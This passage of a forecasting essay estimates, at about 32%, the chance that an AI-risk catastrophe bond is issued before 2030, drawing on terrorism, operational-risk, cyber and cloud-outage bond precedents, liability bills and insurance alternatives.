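Pool Re, which the British government backs, also had an unusual motive, since it describes its mission as protecting taxpayers from the cost of terrorism (Pool Re, 2025). It returned to the market in 2022 with a larger bond in 144A format (Intelligent Insurer's *UK mutual reinsurer Pool Re lifts terrorism ILS catastrophe bond to £100m*), and again in 2025 and 2026. American insurers have less reason to copy it, since a federal programme, which Trout and colleagues call "a straight subsidy", already covers much of their terrorism risk.

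Credit Suisse wanted to hold less capital, so it arranged a bond to cover losses above CHF 3.5 billion from events such as fraud and failed systems. The insurer Zurich sold the bank a policy and passed most of the risk to the vehicle that issued the bond. The bank had hoped to sell CHF 630 million of notes but cut the target to about CHF 200 million before launch (Artemis' *Credit Suisse operational risk cat bond target lowered to CHF200m*). In the end, investors provided CHF 220 million and Zurich provided CHF 50 million.

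The cover reduced Credit Suisse's risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate a bank's minimum capital, by CHF 1.25 billion, according to Artemis' *Operational Re cat bond helps Credit Suisse RWA capital position*. If the bank had to hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the deal freed CHF 125 million. At a 12% return on capital, this was worth CHF 15 million a year, or 5.6% of the CHF 270 million of cover. The bank could have paid that much in annual premiums and broken even without ever making a claim.

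No other bank is known to have followed. *Risk managers wary of op risk securitisation* predicted this soon after the deal, because it had taken years to complete, drawn less interest than hoped, and faced new capital rules. Credit Suisse did two more deals, the second for $461 million (Artemis' *Credit Suisse gets $461m Operational Re III op-risk cat bond coverage*). Dey reported that the notes had not paid out when the bank collapsed in March 2023.

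These cases suggest that a new kind of bond needs one determined sponsor far more than it needs many sponsors. This makes issuance before 2030 slightly more likely, since the forecast requires only one deal, but it also gives less reason to expect that a first AI-risk bond would create a market.

### A rough base rate

The first AI-risk bond will probably take less time to follow the first AI insurance than earlier bonds took to follow theirs. Insurers had sold cyber cover for about 25 years before the first cyber bond, and Pool Re had existed for 26 years before its first bond. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, so a similar delay would put the first AI-risk bond in the early 2040s. But for much of those 25 years investors had never seen a bond on a technological risk, and Hannover Re's cloud-outage bond came only a year after Beazley's first cyber bond.

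Counting new perils gives a better starting point. Between 2016 and 2026, sponsors brought at least five to the bond market: operational risk, pandemics, terrorism, cyber and cloud outages. At that rate, about 1.4 more should arrive by the end of 2029. If each has a one-in-four chance of being AI,

chance of an AI-risk bond = 1 − e^(−1.4 × 0.25) ≈ 30%.

If the count starts in 2003, with Golden Goal Finance, there are six new perils in 24 years and the chance is about 17%. The one-in-four share is a guess, and the list is incomplete. A longer list would raise the rate of new perils, but it would also suggest that more perils other than AI could be the next one.

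The same history suggests a lower figure for large public deals. Cyber risk took ten months to go from a private placement to a 144A bond, and terrorism risk took three years. Cloud-outage risk has so far been placed only privately.

### Adding AI failure to a cyber bond

To issue an AI-risk bond, an insurer that already sponsors cyber bonds would have to settle what its own policies say about AI, get a modelling firm to include AI failures, and persuade investors to accept the wording. Three years is plenty of time to do this. Beazley was marketing a deal in late 2026, and because it staggers its bonds to expire in different Januaries, it may well return for the January 2028, 2029 and 2030 renewals. It would probably price the last of these in December 2029, just before the deadline.

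The modelling could be ready too. CyberCube plans to release the next version of its catastrophe model in mid-2027, according to Artemis. If that version estimates the probability of an AI provider failing, Beazley could use it for the January 2028 renewal.

The harder problem is that sponsors have little motive to mention AI in a bond. A broadly worded indemnity bond may already cover cyber claims caused by an AI failure, and mentioning AI might start an argument about price. Brittany Baker of CyberCube expects that cyber policies may end up covering some AI losses unintentionally. As long as nobody draws attention to those losses, cyber bonds can cover them too.

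Trout and colleagues recommend that Britain's insurance regulator and Lloyd's encourage or direct insurers to stop providing silent AI cover by a fixed date. If that happened, Beazley would have to decide whether its policies cover AI failure, and bond investors would ask whether the bond covers it too. They might insist on excluding it, and a bond that mentions AI only to exclude it would not meet the forecast's terms.

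Beazley has also put $500 million into a Bermuda operation and wants to help turn other insurers' cyber risks into investments, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re 2026-1 cyber cat bond signals Beazley’s expanding growth*. That could make it cheaper for a smaller insurer to try a private deal with an AI clause.

This route has perhaps a 16% chance. Most of that is for a 144A bond, because Beazley and Chubb now normally use that format.

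### A bond on model outages

A parametric bond could follow Cumulus Re closely. A monitoring firm would choose the models, assemble their outage records and set the waiting period, and a reinsurer would estimate how much an outage would cost it. Since Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re every year, it has three chances to add an AI service to the list before 2030. Adding one might take only a few extra paragraphs in the contract.

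Size is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Cumulus Re has grown by about 60% a year since 2024. At that pace it would pass $50 million in 2027 and reach about $140 million in 2029. But it would also have to switch to the 144A format, which Hannover Re has shown no sign of needing to do.

There may be no insured loss for a bond to protect against. Many insurers exclude large outages at model providers, and a reinsurer whose clients don't cover these outages has little use for a bond that does. That could change if insurers start selling businesses cover for AI downtime, as AIG now does for cloud downtime.

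This route also has about a 16% chance, nearly all of it for a private placement.

### A bond on an insurer's AI liability policies

An insurer would first have to sell so much AI liability cover that a single event could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. It would then need some claims experience, a model of the risk, and investors willing to leave their money in the bond during long lawsuits.

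These steps mostly have to happen in order. An insurer that began selling seriously in early 2027 might have a large book of policies after two annual renewals, in early 2029. If it then spent a year on the model and the contract, it would reach investors in early 2030. Trout and colleagues, who are among the optimists, think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and models. Even then, the policies would arrive at about the time the forecast period ends.

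A private deal could skip some steps, for example by covering only claims that the insurer settles within two years, but the chance that a bond will be issued before 2030 is still only about 3%.

### A bond sponsored by an AI developer

A developer would have to open its records to auditors, agree on a trigger, and explain to its shareholders why it was paying 10% or more a year for cover it could afford to do without. The nearest precedent is Credit Suisse, which also insured against its own failures. It took years to complete the deal, even though regulators lowered its capital requirement in return, an incentive AI developers lack because they have no such requirement.

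*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If investors could see the audit results, they could use them to price a bond, but a developer would still have to want to sell one.

Much of the roughly 2% chance comes from the possibility that a developer will issue a small bond for publicity, to show that it stands behind its product.

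### What could bring a bond forward

#### A large loss

The first catastrophe bonds came a few years after Hurricane Andrew. A similar delay after an AI disaster in 2027 would put the first AI-risk bond close to the 2030 deadline or past it. Sponsors might move faster now, because the lawyers, vehicles and specialist funds already exist.

But insurers often respond to an unexpected loss by no longer covering the risk. After the attacks of September 2001 they added exclusions for terrorism, and large construction projects then stalled because lenders required that cover, as Trout and colleagues describe. The first catastrophe bond covering only terrorism was issued more than 17 years later. An AI loss would do most to make a bond likely if it was large enough to frighten reinsurers but small enough that insurers kept selling AI cover. A $2 billion outage might do that, while a $100 billion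 catastrophe could lead insurers to stop selling the cover.

#### Dearer reinsurance

This is the most dependable influence because it affects every insurer that might sponsor a bond. Reinsurance was cheap in late 2026, but catastrophe bonds were getting cheaper too. That November, the insurer Allied World enlarged a bond to $375 million and paid less than it had expected, according to Willard (2026), in *Allied World secures upsized $375m 2001 CAT Re 2026-1 cat bond*. If reinsurance prices rose while investors stayed this keen, an AI clause would be much easier to sell.

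#### A law that creates buyers

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent deleting a stranger's files. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

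Hashim and colleagues mention no insurance requirement in any of the three. Reti and Weil want regulators to require developers to hold a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover as a condition of their licence. The MONITOR Act comes closest to this, as Congress or the regulator could add that condition to a licensing system.

Congress has little time to pass a law that could lead to a bond before 2030. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so it would have to pass by the end of June 2028 for those parts to apply before 2030. A developer would then need time to arrange a bond, so the realistic deadline for passing the law is about the middle of 2027. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

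States could act before Congress does, and none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. So far California, New York and Illinois have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports would help modellers, but requiring them doesn't oblige anyone to buy cover.

A liability law without an insurance requirement could delay a bond. Developers would have more to fear from lawsuits, but insurers might widen their exclusions until courts had interpreted the law. Trout and colleagues think clear rules would eventually make the risk easier to insure. If one party is strictly liable, victims needn't prove it was careless, so an insurer can focus more on how often the technology fails and less on how a jury might assign blame.

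### What could take a bond's place

Insurers are already using exclusions, the cheapest substitute for a bond. Arrangements among developers and governments would matter mainly for the largest losses.

A proposal in Lawfare would require frontier developers to cover the shortfall if one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue. Victims would have less need of a bond, since several rich companies would be liable for the damages. But each developer would also owe money for disasters it couldn't prevent, and a smaller one might want to insure against that.

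American nuclear insurance combines both ideas. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the owners of nuclear plants share about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. If five AI developers split a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe up to $2.6 billion. For Anthropic, that would be about 2% of its cash in late 2026, so it could promise to pay without a bond.

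Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, goes further and proposes that the government insure developers directly. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, with higher fees for riskier training runs. To set the fees, the government would regularly ask experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters were. It would pay a bonus for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, which is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the right answer.

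Such a programme would remove most of the reason for a developer-sponsored bond. It would affect insurers' bonds much less, because Trout intends it for losses too large for private insurance. Publishing the government's survey might even help investors, who lack an independent estimate of the risk. Trout also wants the programme to expire or to shift more of the risk to private companies over time.

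Pool Re is the best evidence that government cover can lead to bonds as well as compete with them. This state-backed reinsurer has sponsored more terrorism bonds than the private insurance industry has, because its owners and the government want investors to bear some of the loss before taxpayers do. An AI version of Pool Re might become the most natural sponsor of an AI-risk bond, but it is very unlikely to exist, let alone issue a bond, by the end of 2029.

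### The probabilities

No one appears to have published a probability that an AI-risk bond will be issued. In the closest statements, Baker says AI "will certainly bring opportunity to the ILS market" but gives no date, and Reti and Weil expect a market worth billions "within years" but don't say how likely it is. The figures below are therefore judgements, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably choose others.

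The routes share causes, so they aren't independent. More expensive reinsurance, for example, would make both a cyber bond with an AI clause and an outage bond more attractive. We can allow for this simply by considering two scenarios. In the first, which has perhaps a 40% chance, reinsurers raise their prices for cyber and AI risk by the end of 2028 because of a large loss or a general shortage of capital. In the second, reinsurance stays cheap.

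| Route | Reinsurance stays cheap (60%) | Reinsurance gets dearer (40%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure in a cyber bond | 8% | 28% | 16% |
| Bond on model outages | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| Insurer's AI liability policies | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Developer-sponsored bond | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| At least one | 19% | 51% | 32% |

Adding up the four combined figures would give 37%, which is too high because it counts some futures twice. Treating the routes as independent would give 33%, so accounting for their shared cause barely changes the total. Reinsurance prices are still worth watching, because a bond is nearly three times as likely to be issued if they rise. If the chance of a rise were 25% instead of 40%, the total would be 27%, and if it were 60%, the total would be 38%.

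| Outcome by 31 December 2029 | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Private placement of any size | 20% | 10–30% |
| Rule 144A bond of at least $50m | 16% | 8–25% |
| Either | 32% | 20–45% |

The best estimate is slightly above the base rate because the two most likely routes only require a sponsor to amend a bond it already knows how to sell. The strongest argument for a lower estimate is that sponsors could have made that amendment in 2025 or 2026 and, as far as anyone can tell, didn't. The argument for a higher estimate is that businesses may depend on AI far more heavily in 2029 than in 2026, so a three-year record of caution may be a poor guide to what insurers will do then.

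### Signs to watch

Anyone following the question should look first at the wording of each new cyber bond and each Cumulus Re renewal, because either could settle it. Short of that, these developments should move the overall estimate of 32%:

| Sign | Reasonable new estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber reinsurance prices rise sharply at the January 2028 renewals | About 50% |
| Lloyd's or a regulator sets a deadline for ending silent AI cover | About 40% |
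| A major modelling firm publishes a probability for the failure of an AI provider | About 37% |
| Congress passes a law by mid-2027 that makes developers buy cover | About 45% |
| Cyber bonds start to exclude AI failure | About 20% |
| No AI-risk bond by the end of 2028 | Below 20% |

The estimates assume that each sign appears alone. An exclusion in a cyber bond would be worth reading closely, because it might prompt the sponsor to seek separate cover for the excluded risk. A sharp rise in reinsurance prices at the January 2029 renewals would deserve less weight than one a year earlier, because a sponsor would have only months to bring a new kind of bond to market before 2030.
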